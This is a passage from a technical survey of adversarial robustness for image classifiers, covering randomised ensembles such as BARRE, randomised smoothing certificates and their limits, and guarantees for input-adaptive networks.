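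Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for three networks the best choice always takes one of four forms: one network alone, an equal draw between two, an equal draw among all three, or the 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 split. Counting which network plays which part, there are ten possibilities to check. For larger ensembles, they use a search called optimal sampling probability:

1. Start with equal probabilities.
2. Attack the ensemble on every training image, and record the share of images on which each network fails.
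3. Lower each network's probability in proportion to that share.
4. Adjust the probabilities so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 with smaller and smaller adjustments, and keep the best result.

The ensemble's risk is a convex function of the probabilities, so the search cannot get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It converges to the lowest risk on the training images, provided that the attack in step 2 always finds the worst change.

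Meunier and colleagues had proposed a very similar search in 2021 and proved a bound on how fast it converges. With four networks and a perfect attack, the bound guarantees a risk within 0.1 of the best after 1,600 rounds. They also point out that finding the worst change is usually NP-hard, so in practice the search has to use an imperfect attack.

### Training networks to be drawn at random

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, short for Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles. Boosting means training models one after another so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the ones before. BARRE works as follows:

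1. Train the first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Copy its weights into a new network, add that network to the ensemble and give all members equal probabilities.
3. For each batch of training images, attack the whole ensemble, including the new network.
4. Update only the new network's weights, so that it does better on the attacked images.
5. Every few passes through the data, recalculate the best probabilities.
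6. When the new network has finished training, copy it to start the next one, and continue until the ensemble is complete.

Unlike boosted adversarial training, BARRE includes the new network in the attack. This keeps the new network's risk low and makes its weak spots differ from those of the other networks. In terms of the theorem for two networks, BARRE is designed to make $r_2$ small and $p$ large.

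The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the expected accuracy under ARC, the attack that targets an ensemble's members one at a time. MRBoost is a boosting method for fixed ensembles, which average the scores of all their members.

| Defence | Networks stored | Networks run per prediction | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
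| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 1 | 80.96 | 48.72 |
| Random draw, independent adversarial training | 4 | 1 | 80.99 | 51.43 |
| Random draw, MRBoost networks | 4 | 1 | 83.13 | 51.82 |
| Random draw, BARRE networks | 4 | 1 | 83.54 | 52.13 |
| Fixed ensemble, MRBoost networks | 4 | 4 | 85.07 | 52.15 |

BARRE gained 3.4 percentage points of robust accuracy over a single network with no extra computation per prediction. It practically matched the robust accuracy of a fixed ensemble of four networks, which needs four times as much computation. The saving is arguably smaller than fourfold, since a fixed ensemble of three networks had the same reported accuracies as the one with four. The fixed ensemble is 1.5 points more accurate than BARRE on unaltered images.

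Most of the improvement does not depend on BARRE's training method. Choosing at random among four networks that differ only in their random starting weights gains 2.7 points, and BARRE adds another 0.7. The operator has to train and store four networks instead of one.

Choosing the probabilities sometimes matters more. An ensemble of five MobileNetV1 networks trained with MRBoost had 48.05% robust accuracy with equal probabilities. The search for the best probabilities removed the fifth network and gave the other four 1/4 each, which raised robust accuracy to 48.91%.

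These gains are small compared with what the theory allows. If all four ResNet-18 networks in the BARRE ensemble were as robust as the first, the lower limit on risk would be about 0.13, which corresponds to 87% robust accuracy. That is higher than the ensemble's clean accuracy, so it is out of reach in practice. With two networks, robust accuracy rose from 48.7% to 50.5%. If both had the same risk and were chosen with equal probability, only about 3.6% of test images would be matching-pennies inputs. The gain is probably small because, on most of the images where the attack fools one network, some single change fools both.

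### Proved limits and measured risk

The theorems on randomised ensembles hold for any networks, however deep, and any closed and bounded set of allowed changes. But they concern true risks, while the BARRE experiments measured risk under an attack, which may be lower than the true risk.

A weak attack is particularly unreliable for identifying matching-pennies inputs, because it can find one change that fools network A and another that fools B but miss a change that fools both. An evaluator could therefore measure $p=0.20$ when the true value is 0.03. If the networks' risks are 0.50 and 0.54, a fair draw between them would then appear to have a risk of 0.42, when its true risk is slightly higher than the better network's 0.50.

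Dbouk and Shanbhag reduced this danger by using ARC for both single networks and ensembles. They also calculated the expected accuracy from the known probabilities, which avoided sampling error. However, ARC has been proven to find harmful changes only for linear classifiers with two labels. The 3.4-point gain is therefore good evidence that random draws can help, but not a guarantee.

Earlier measurements are weaker. In 2021 Meunier and colleagues reported a gain of just over one percentage point for mixtures of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They tested with versions of PGD adapted to mixtures, because ARC did not exist yet. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long.

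All these risks also assume that the attacker gets only one attempt. With unlimited attempts, an attacker succeeds on every input where at least one of the networks is vulnerable, which is at least 54% of inputs in the example with risks of 0.50 and 0.54. The fair draw is then no better than the less robust network, however many matching-pennies inputs there are.

### With two labels, a fixed classifier can do as well

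Instead of drawing a network at random or always using one network from the draw, a defender could build a different fixed classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, for problems with two labels, every randomised classifier can be matched or beaten on adversarial risk by some fixed classifier.

The fixed counterpart comes from applying a threshold to $q(x)$, the probability that the randomised classifier gives the label 1 to input $x$. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the fixed classifier answers 1 when $q(x)>t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an image has the correct label 1 and the attacker can lower $q$ to 0.3 but no further. The randomised classifier is then wrong with probability 0.7, and the fixed classifier is wrong for every threshold of 0.3 or more, which is 70% of all thresholds. The same calculation works for images labelled 0.

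The average risk of the fixed classifiers over all thresholds therefore equals the risk of the randomised one, so at least one threshold gives a fixed classifier whose risk is no higher than that of the randomised one. The argument works because the change that lowers $q$ the most is the worst change for every threshold, so these fixed classifiers never produce a matching-pennies input.

In the example with points at −1, 0 and 1, the random draw gives the label +1 with probability 1/2 on the outer parts of the line and never in the middle. A classifier that answers +1 only where this probability exceeds 1/2 therefore always answers −1. Its risk is 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the random draw.

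The fixed classifier that matches a random draw may lie outside the family the defender started with. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four data points and two labels in which no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but choosing between two linear classifiers with equal probability gives a risk of 1/4. Some fixed classifier matches this risk, but it cannot be linear. The researchers also show that randomising brings no benefit if the family is closed under union and intersection. A family is closed in this way if, for any two of its classifiers, it also contains one that answers 1 when either does and one that answers 1 only when both do.

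The fixed counterpart of a randomised ensemble is a weighted vote, which runs every member, adds up the probabilities of drawing those that answer 1 and compares the total with the threshold. With four members, this takes four times as much computation as drawing one and running it. In two-label problems, then, a random draw needs less computation or a simpler family of classifiers, but some fixed classifier can match its robustness.

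This is consistent with the theorem by Pinot and colleagues that a mixture can beat any fixed two-label classifier, because their attacker is penalised for each change and ignores weaknesses that rarely lead to an error. The threshold argument assumes an attacker who exploits every weakness within the budget.

### With more labels, it may not

The threshold argument does not hold with three or more labels, because a single number cannot describe the label probabilities. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study an example in which randomising lowers the risk below that of every possible fixed classifier.

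Five equally likely images, each with a different label, are arranged in a ring. Any two neighbours are close enough for the attacker to turn both into the same altered image, but images that are not neighbours are too far apart for this.

A fixed classifier must give one label to the altered image that two neighbours share, so it fails on at least one of them. In a ring of five images, it can therefore be robust on at most two, because no two of the robust images can be neighbours. It fails on the other three, so its lowest possible risk is 3/5.

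A randomised classifier can give the shared image each neighbour's label with probability 1/2. Every original image then gets its correct label at least half the time under any attack, and the risk is 1/2. No randomised classifier can do better. An attacker can turn any two neighbours into the same input, so their lowest probabilities of a correct answer under attack add up to at most 1. Summing over the five pairs counts each image twice, so the five probabilities total at most 2.5 and average at most 1/2.

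The randomisation gap is the difference between the best fixed risk and the best randomised risk, here 1/10. A ring of four images has no gap, because a fixed classifier can be robust on two opposite images, which matches the best randomised risk of 1/2. Having many labels does not guarantee a gap either. If the attacker can turn any of three images into the same altered image, and a fourth image shares an altered image with just one of those three, the best risk is 1/2 for both fixed and randomised classifiers.

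The gap is much larger in some arrangements. Suppose there are $K$ images with different labels, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered image, but never three. A fixed classifier can be robust on only one image, so its best risk is $1-1/K$. A randomised classifier can again split the probability equally between the two possible labels, and its best risk is 1/2. With ten images, the best risk is 0.9 for a fixed classifier and 0.5 for a randomised one. As $K$ grows, the gap approaches 1/2.

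This arrangement is possible in the ℓ2 norm but not in ℓ∞. In ℓ∞, if every pair of images in a group can be altered into the same image, then the whole group can be altered into a single image. But Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct more complicated arrangements in ℓ∞ with gaps approaching 1/2, in which several images can have the same label.

A positive gap provably requires at least one of three patterns. In the first, every two images in a group share an altered image, but no altered image is shared by the whole group. The second is a ring with an odd number of images, at least five, in which only neighbours conflict. The third is a ring of the same kind in which all pairs except neighbours conflict. These patterns make a gap possible, but whether it occurs also depends on how likely each image is. The results cover only distributions with finitely many possible inputs.

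The usual image benchmarks probably do not contain such patterns, which all require images with different labels to be so close that the attacker can make them identical. If no two images with different labels are that close, some fixed classifier is right on every image under attack, and the gap is zero. Hu and colleagues, in their work on LiResNet, cite evidence that the classes in many standard datasets are far enough apart for this. BARRE's gain on CIFAR-10 therefore probably reflects the limits of the networks and their training, and a better fixed network could in principle achieve it too.

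### Turning a randomised classifier into a fixed one

The threshold argument for two labels shows that a good fixed classifier exists, without requiring one to trust any particular draw. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a method that also works with more labels. The defender makes the random draws in advance and keeps them:

1. Draw $t$ random seeds, each of which settles all the random choices for one prediction.
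2. To label an input, run the classifier once with each seed.
3. Return the majority label, and use the same seeds for every later input.

The vote is a fixed classifier, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. The attacker may know the seeds. The paper proves that, with high probability over the choice of seeds, the vote's risk under attack stays closely related to that of the original classifier if $t$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

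If the randomised classifier labels an altered image correctly with a probability above 1/2, the chance that the majority is wrong on it shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows. Adding up these chances over all the altered images gives an upper bound on the chance that the majority is wrong on any of them. The logarithm appears because a modest increase in $t$ makes up for a huge increase in the number of images.

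That number is still enormous for photographs. On CIFAR-10, if each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to 8/255, each can take up to 17 settings, so there can be $17^{3072}$ altered versions of one image. Suppose the randomised classifier is right with probability at least 0.9 on each version. By a standard bound, about 27,000 seeds are enough for a vote to be right on all of them with 99% probability. If the classifier is right with probability 0.6, about 435,000 seeds are enough. Fewer might also be enough, but these figures show that the guarantee can require a great deal of computation.

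Voting also loses the benefit of a random draw that is right only half the time. On a matching-pennies input with two equally likely networks, a vote over many seeds is nearly tied, and the network with slightly more seeds decides the answer, so the attacker can target that network and win every time. The vote is a fixed classifier, so in the five-image ring no set of seeds can bring its risk below 3/5.

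The method works best when the original risk is already low. If the average risk is 0.1, at most a quarter of images can have an error probability of 0.4 or more under attack, and a vote among enough copies would classify all the others correctly. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* leaves open how to train a classifier directly for a fixed set of seeds instead of voting among copies of the original.

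## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to copies of an image and takes a majority vote over a network's predictions on them. This vote has a robustness certificate, whatever network is used.

### Why noise gives a proof

In a guessing game, a player knows two images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Someone picks one by tossing a coin, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value and shows the player the result. If the original images are a distance $r$ apart in ℓ2, the best possible player identifies the chosen one with probability $\Phi(r/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With σ = 0.5, this probability is 54% for images 0.1 apart and 69% for images 0.5 apart.

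A classifier's answers can serve as guesses in this game, where no player can be right more than 69% of the time if the images are 0.5 apart. A network therefore cannot answer "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies of one image and only 40% of those of the other, because a player who guessed the first image whenever it answered "cat" would be right 75% of the time. In general, the share of noisy copies that get a given label can differ between the two images by at most $2\Phi(r/2\sigma)-1$, the total variation distance between the two clouds of noisy images, which is 0.38 here. If the network gives a label to 90% of the noisy copies of one image, it must therefore give that label to at least 52% of those of the other, which is still a majority.

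The smoothed classifier $g$ built from a base classifier $f$ is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

It is a fixed function, although computing it takes random draws, and the certificate applies to $g$ and not to $f$.

### Certificates from differential privacy

The first certificates of this kind came from research on databases. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. The publisher adds enough noise that changing a record barely alters the probability of any published result. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised procedure $A$ then has to satisfy

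$$\Pr(A(x)\in S)\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(A(x')\in S)+\gamma$$

for every set $S$ of outcomes and every two images $x$ and $x'$ that differ by no more than the attack size $L$.

Suppose the network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and let $y_k$ be the average score of label $k$ over the noise. The inequality implies that an attack can lower the top label's average to no less than $(y_k-\gamma)/e^{\epsilon}$, and can raise a rival's to no more than $e^{\epsilon}y_i+\gamma$. The top label is therefore safe if

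$$y_k>e^{2\epsilon}\max_{i\neq k}y_i+(1+e^{\epsilon})\gamma.$$

Their main experiments used $\epsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, which require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 times $L$. With these values, the condition becomes $y_k>7.39\,y_i+0.19$. Average scores of 0.90 and 0.05 satisfy it, while 0.90 and 0.10 narrowly fail.

This was enough to certify an ImageNet classifier, which earlier methods could not do. One network had 59% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09, and its clean accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 77.5% without the defence. The radii were small partly because the privacy inequality is loose. For noise of 0.5, a top label with probability 0.90 and a runner-up with 0.10, the inequality certifies a radius of only about 0.20 with the best choice of $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, while the guessing game alone certifies 0.52.

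### The largest radius the votes allow

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact limit by considering the worst possible base classifier. This is the classifier that loses the most "cat" votes when the attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, among all those that answer "cat" on at least a share $p$ of the image's noisy copies.

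The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, gives the answer. The worst classifier assigns "cat" to the noisy images that are most typical of the original compared with the altered version. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, those are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. After the move, this classifier still answers "cat" with probability

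$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\Big).$$

With σ = 0.5 and $p=0.90$, the probability is 81% after a move of 0.2, 68% after 0.4 and 53% after 0.6. It falls to one half at $r=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, or 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. No other classifier with the same share of votes has a lower probability after the same move, so 0.64 is a certified radius for all of them.

If $p_A$ is the probability of the top label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, the general formula is

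$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

In the example, $p_B=0.10$ again gives a radius of 0.64. If the remaining 10% of votes are spread so that no other label gets more than 2%, the radius rises to 0.83.

The formula is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from σ and the two probabilities alone. For any change longer than $R$, Cohen and colleagues can construct a base classifier that has the same probabilities at the original image but a different winner at the altered one. A particular smoothed classifier may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, a classifier on a line might answer "dog" only in one short interval, chosen so that noise centred on the interval's midpoint lands inside it 40% of the time. Noise centred anywhere else lands there less often, so the smoothed classifier never answers "dog" and no attack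 can change its label. But at the midpoint the winning label has only 60% of the votes, so with σ = 1 the formula certifies a radius of only 0.25.

Smoothing also bounds a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that $\Phi^{-1}$ of any label's probability, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the constant is at most 2 for every base network. This bound comes entirely from the noise, whereas margin certificates for 1-Lipschitz networks get a similar one by constraining each layer.

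### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as a guess at the winner.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the label's true probability that is valid with 99.9% confidence.
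4. If the bound is above one half, report the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies matter because reusing the first batch for the estimate would make a label that came first there by luck look too strong.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of failure. With σ = 0.5 and $\alpha=0.001$, the certified radius is about 1.23 for 1,000 copies, 1.9 for 100,000 and 2.4 for ten million. Each of these hundredfold increases in the number of copies adds between 0.5 and 0.7 to the radius.

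Using more noisy copies increases the certified radius less when the vote is divided. If 90% of the copies agree, the radius is about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and about 0.63 with 100,000, close to the 0.64 that unlimited copies would give.

### What the confidence covers

The 99.9% refers to the random draws made during certification. With at least that probability, the procedure either abstains or reports a label that truly wins the vote everywhere within the reported radius. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the label look stronger than it is, not the share of attacks that succeed.

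The failure probability applies to each certificate separately, so up to ten in 10,000 certificates could be false on average. Cohen and colleagues give a small correction for whole test sets. For their ImageNet result of 49% certified accuracy on 500 images, it gives a lower bound of about 48% with 99.9% confidence. Testing only 500 images creates a larger uncertainty, of about four percentage points either way, in the estimate for the full validation set.

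Lecuyer and colleagues name two ways an attacker can increase the chance of a false certificate. The attacker can have the same altered image certified repeatedly until an unlucky draw of noise produces one, or can gain control of the source of randomness.

A certificate also applies to the label that wins the vote over the full noise distribution, which a small sample may not reveal. An attacker can stay inside the certified radius but push the winner's share down to just over one half, so that a user with a few hundred noisy copies cannot tell which label is ahead. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues then abstains, which may itself be harmful in a system that needs an answer. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. For example, with σ = 0.5 and a 90% share at the original input, the winner keeps at least 60% of the votes within a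 radius of 0.51.

### What it costs to run

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using one graphics processor from 2018. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two months, compared with less than a minute for LiResNet's margin certificates.

Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. On ImageNet with noise of 0.25, a vote over 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, gave the correct label for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. A vote over 10,000 copies was correct for 69% and abstained on only 1%. The larger vote mislabelled most of the images on which the smaller vote had abstained, so the extra copies improved accuracy only slightly.

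Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 300 noisy copies were typically enough to certify a CIFAR-10 image with their method, which took 42 times as long as a single run. Choosing a label took 25 copies and three times as long as a single run. They suggest that some systems could act only on certified predictions and pass the rest to a person. In their CIFAR-10 test, more than 60% of images had a certified radius of at least 0.05, and 93.9% of the predicted labels for those images were correct.

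### Depth drops out of the proof

The formula for the radius contains only σ and the vote shares, so a network with 1,000 layers and a very large Lipschitz constant gets the same radius as a one-layer network with the same σ and vote shares. The product bound, by contrast, usually gets worse with every layer. Cohen and colleagues applied smoothing to a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 when most other certified methods could handle only small networks.

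The network has to classify noisy images correctly, and the noise is large. At σ = 0.5, it typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in ℓ2 distance, more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. An ordinary network is not trained on such images. When Lecuyer and colleagues added noise only during prediction, not training, certified accuracy fell almost to zero.

The usual remedy is to add fresh noise to every training image. In experiments by Lecuyer and colleagues, this lengthened each training step by at most 1.5%, far less than adversarial training does. Cohen and colleagues found that training works best with the same noise level as prediction, and that too little noise in training seems to do more harm than too much.

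Depth can still affect the result through accuracy on noisy images. Smoothing beat the strongest rival certification method at every radius with the 110-layer network, and at all but the smallest radii with a small residual network. The two networks also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

### Noise at inner layers

A designer can also add the noise after one of the network's layers. The proof then doesn't depend on the later layers, because no calculation on a noisy result can recover information that the noise has hidden. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity of the earlier layers, which is the largest change in their output that an attacker can cause. If those layers double the attacker's change, the noise must double to hide it.

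Lecuyer and colleagues usually placed the noise after the first convolution, whose sensitivity is easy to bound. To place it deeper in the network, the designer has to multiply the layers' sensitivities, and the product bound becomes a problem again. At a sensitivity of 1.1 per layer, noise placed after ten layers must be 2.6 times as strong as noise added to the image.

Two things can void such a guarantee. A residual connection that starts before the noise and ends after it would carry a clean copy of the signal past the noise. Training can also enlarge the weights before the noise until the noise is negligible compared with the signal. To prevent this, Lecuyer and colleagues rescaled those weights throughout training to keep the sensitivity fixed.

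Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, turned this into a general theorem. They measure how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are by the Rényi divergence of order $\lambda$,

$$D_\lambda(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\int q\,\Big(\frac pq\Big)^{\lambda},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, it becomes the more familiar Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $\Delta$ be the ℓ2 sensitivity of the layers before the noise to any change within the budget, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For any original image and any altered version within the budget, the network's output distributions then satisfy

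$$D_\lambda\le\frac{\lambda\,\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The theorem has a counterpart for other kinds of noise in the exponential family, a broad class of distributions.

A second theorem converts the divergence into a limit on lost accuracy. If the divergence is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(m)-R(m)\;\le\;1-e^{-\epsilon}\,\mathbb E_x\big[e^{-H(m(x))}\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the label probabilities, which is zero when the network always gives an image the same label and grows as its answers become more varied. Here the network answers after one noisy run, and the result limits only its average error.

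With noise of 0.5 added to the image and an attack budget of 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 for $\lambda=1$. If the network's answers never vary, an attack can lower accuracy by at most 39 percentage points. If the network gives every image one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the limit rises to 56 points. With a budget of zero, the limit for this second network is still 28 points, although there is no attack. The bound that Pinot and colleagues proved in 2021 does not have this defect, because it depends only on the total variation distance. For a budget of 0.5, it is 38 points for both networks.

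The 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 used a 28-layer wide residual network and pixel values from −1 to 1. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.06, which is close to the usual limit of 8/255 for values from 0 to 1. It averaged its gradients over 80 draws.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 38.4 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.6 |
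| Noise of 0.32 on the image | 87.6 | 56.6 |
| Noise of 0.5 on the image | 82.4 | 58.7 |
| Noise of 1.55 after the first layer | 90.0 | 52.6 |

The guarantee depends only on the ratio of noise to sensitivity, so the last row does not show that the inner layer tolerates more noise in any useful sense.

The attack was also too weak to support the apparent lead over adversarial training. Undefended networks normally lose nearly all their accuracy at this budget, but the one tested here kept 38.4%. With noise of 0.32, accuracy was 64.1% after 15 attack steps and 56.6% after 20, so it was still falling when the attack stopped. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many more draws would make their results less favourable. On ImageNet, noise of 0.1 left only 6.1% accuracy under PGD.

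The proved accuracies are lower, but better attacks cannot reduce them. Pinot and colleagues (2021) report a CIFAR-10 classifier with over 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed 45% under ℓ2 changes of 0.5, equivalent to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The voting classifier of Cohen and colleagues had 77% clean accuracy and 61% certified accuracy at that radius. Voting requires thousands of runs per image, but it gives a stronger guarantee than a single noisy answer.

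### The accuracy lost to noise

The certified radius would grow in proportion to σ if the vote shares stayed the same, but stronger noise hides more of the image and changes them. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, in per cent. Each column from 0.25 onwards gives the certified accuracy at that ℓ2 radius.

| Noise σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
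| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

Networks of this 110-layer design reach about 93% accuracy without noise, so noise of 0.5 lowers it by roughly 27 points before any attack. The zeros come from sampling, because with 100,000 noisy copies even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 3.8σ, or about 0.95 for noise of 0.25.

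The user has to choose the noise level σ in advance and use the same value for easy and hard images. Letting σ vary with the image requires a different proof, because an attacker who changes the image could then also change the noise.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an image's height and width are doubled, a classifier can make the same predictions under twice the noise, with twice the certified radius. It can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise, and then classify the smaller image. On ImageNet, noise of 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Noise of 0.5 gave 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

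### The penalty for changing every pixel

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $r$ may change all $d$ input values by $r$, for an ℓ2 change of $r\sqrt d$. An ℓ2 radius $R$ therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to $R/\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the radius of 0.64 shrinks to about 3/255. On ImageNet images with 150,528 values, it shrinks to about 0.4/255, less than half a step on the usual 0–255 scale.

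A better calculation from the same vote shares cannot remove this penalty for Gaussian noise, because the radius formula is tight. For any change longer than $R$, including one spread evenly over all the pixels, some classifier with those vote shares fails.

An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255, the standard limit on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1.5, the best certified accuracy in the table is only 14%. On ImageNet, covering perturbations of up to 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, but noise with standard deviation 1.0 certifies a radius of at most 3.8, even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same label.

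The amount of noise that large images tolerate and the penalty both grow with the square root of $d$, so in principle the tolerance could cancel the penalty. That would work for a task that a classifier can solve equally well on tiny images. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes depend on finer detail, and clean accuracy had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.

Lecuyer and colleagues saw the same weakness when they attacked their CIFAR-10 network. Under ℓ2 attacks it was about as accurate as an adversarially trained network, but at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 its accuracy was 0%, compared with 22% for the other network. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms. Laplace noise, for example, gives certificates in ℓ1.

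### Removing the noise first

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered by removing the noise before classification. The proof allows the base classifier to be any function, so it can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier trained without noise. Lecuyer and colleagues took a step towards this by placing a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, in front of an existing ImageNet classifier. They added the noise inside the autoencoder and then briefly trained the classifier on its output, so they didn't have to train the large network from scratch.

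Diffusion models are better suited to denoising. They generate images by starting from pure Gaussian noise and removing it in stages, so they are already trained to denoise images at many noise levels. For each vote, the user adds noise to the image, has the diffusion model estimate the clean image and passes the estimate to the classifier. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined a ready-made diffusion model and classifier in this way and reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for the 2019 method.

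DiffPure also cleans images with a diffusion model, but it has no certificate because it does not count votes over many noisy copies. Denoised smoothing has a certificate, but it has to run the diffusion model once for every vote. The denoiser does not change the radius formula, so the sampling limit and the ℓ∞ penalty remain.

On ImageNet, the best margin certificates of 2025 and 2026 are still much weaker than those obtained by adding noise. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14, while the smoothed network from 2019 had 49% at more than three times that radius. At a radius of 1, the smoothed network had 37%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt.

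The results differ on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt has 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42, while the 2019 smoothed networks had 61% at 0.25 and 43% at 0.5. LipNeXt's certificates also have no sampling error.

### Network traffic and malware

Noise certificates can be more practical when the input has few values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies them to language models that read a text description of a network connection and decide whether it is an attack. The noise affects only the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. Each dataset has 14 to 27 such features, so the square-root penalty is about 4 to 5, compared with 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

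The attacker may change each of these features by 0.05 on a normalised scale. At the ℓ2 radius that covers this budget, Li reports certified accuracies of 55% to 100% on two of three datasets for models trained on noisy examples, compared with 14% to 57% without that training. On the third dataset, the standard training recipe reached at most 24%. Adding more noisy copies of each example raised certified accuracy to 76% for one model and 69% for another.

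Each certificate used only 200 noisy copies, because every copy requires a run of a large language model. At σ = 0.25, the certified radius is at most 0.46 even when all 200 answers agree. The smallest median radius that Li reports is about 0.45, so the number of copies probably limited many of the certificates more than the model's stability did.

Adding noise specifically to the attacker's features mattered less than the design suggests. Noise on a random set of features gave results within two points, on average, of noise on the attacker's features, provided that training and certification used the same set. The certificates also assume that the attacker cannot alter any features outside the attacker's set.

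Gaussian noise suits discrete features less well. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) therefore delete random groups of a program's features, add noise to some of the rest and take a majority vote over 50 altered copies. They calculate the confidence in the vote with the Wilson interval, an approximation whose true error rate can exceed the stated one. Cohen and colleagues use an exact interval, which avoids this problem and is therefore safer for a certificate.

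## Guarantees for networks that adapt to each input

An input-adaptive network selects its configuration based on the input, whereas the randomised networks described earlier draw theirs independently of the input. Adapting can save computation on easy images or allow special treatment for difficult ones. But a small change to the image can then alter which configuration is selected, as well as the label each configuration gives.

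### Four kinds of adaptation

An early-exit network has extra classifiers attached to some of its intermediate layers. As *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) explains, the network checks its confidence at each classifier and can stop once it is high enough. A 100-layer network might label a clear photograph after 20 layers and run all 100 only for a blurred one.

Routing sends each image to one of several complete networks. A separate selector can choose the network, or the choice can depend on how confident one of the networks is.

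Test-time adaptation runs an optimisation for each image before the network makes its prediction. This optimisation either alters the image to remove a suspected attack or adjusts the network's weights or activations.

The fourth kind chooses the noise level σ in randomised smoothing separately for each image. An image that stays recognisable under heavy noise could get a larger certified radius from a higher σ, while a less distinct image needs a lower σ to get the right label.

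### A certificate must also cover the choice

Let $c(x)$ be the configuration chosen for input $x$, and $f_c$ the network in that configuration. If an attack adds $\delta$ to the input, the label becomes $f_{c(x+\delta)}(x+\delta)$. A certificate for the original configuration covers only $f_{c(x)}(x+\delta)$, which the adaptive network may not compute.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found this error in a published method. A cascade runs several networks in a fixed order and returns the first label that a network can certify at the required radius, or the last network's label if none can. Earlier papers counted the whole cascade as certified whenever one of its networks was.

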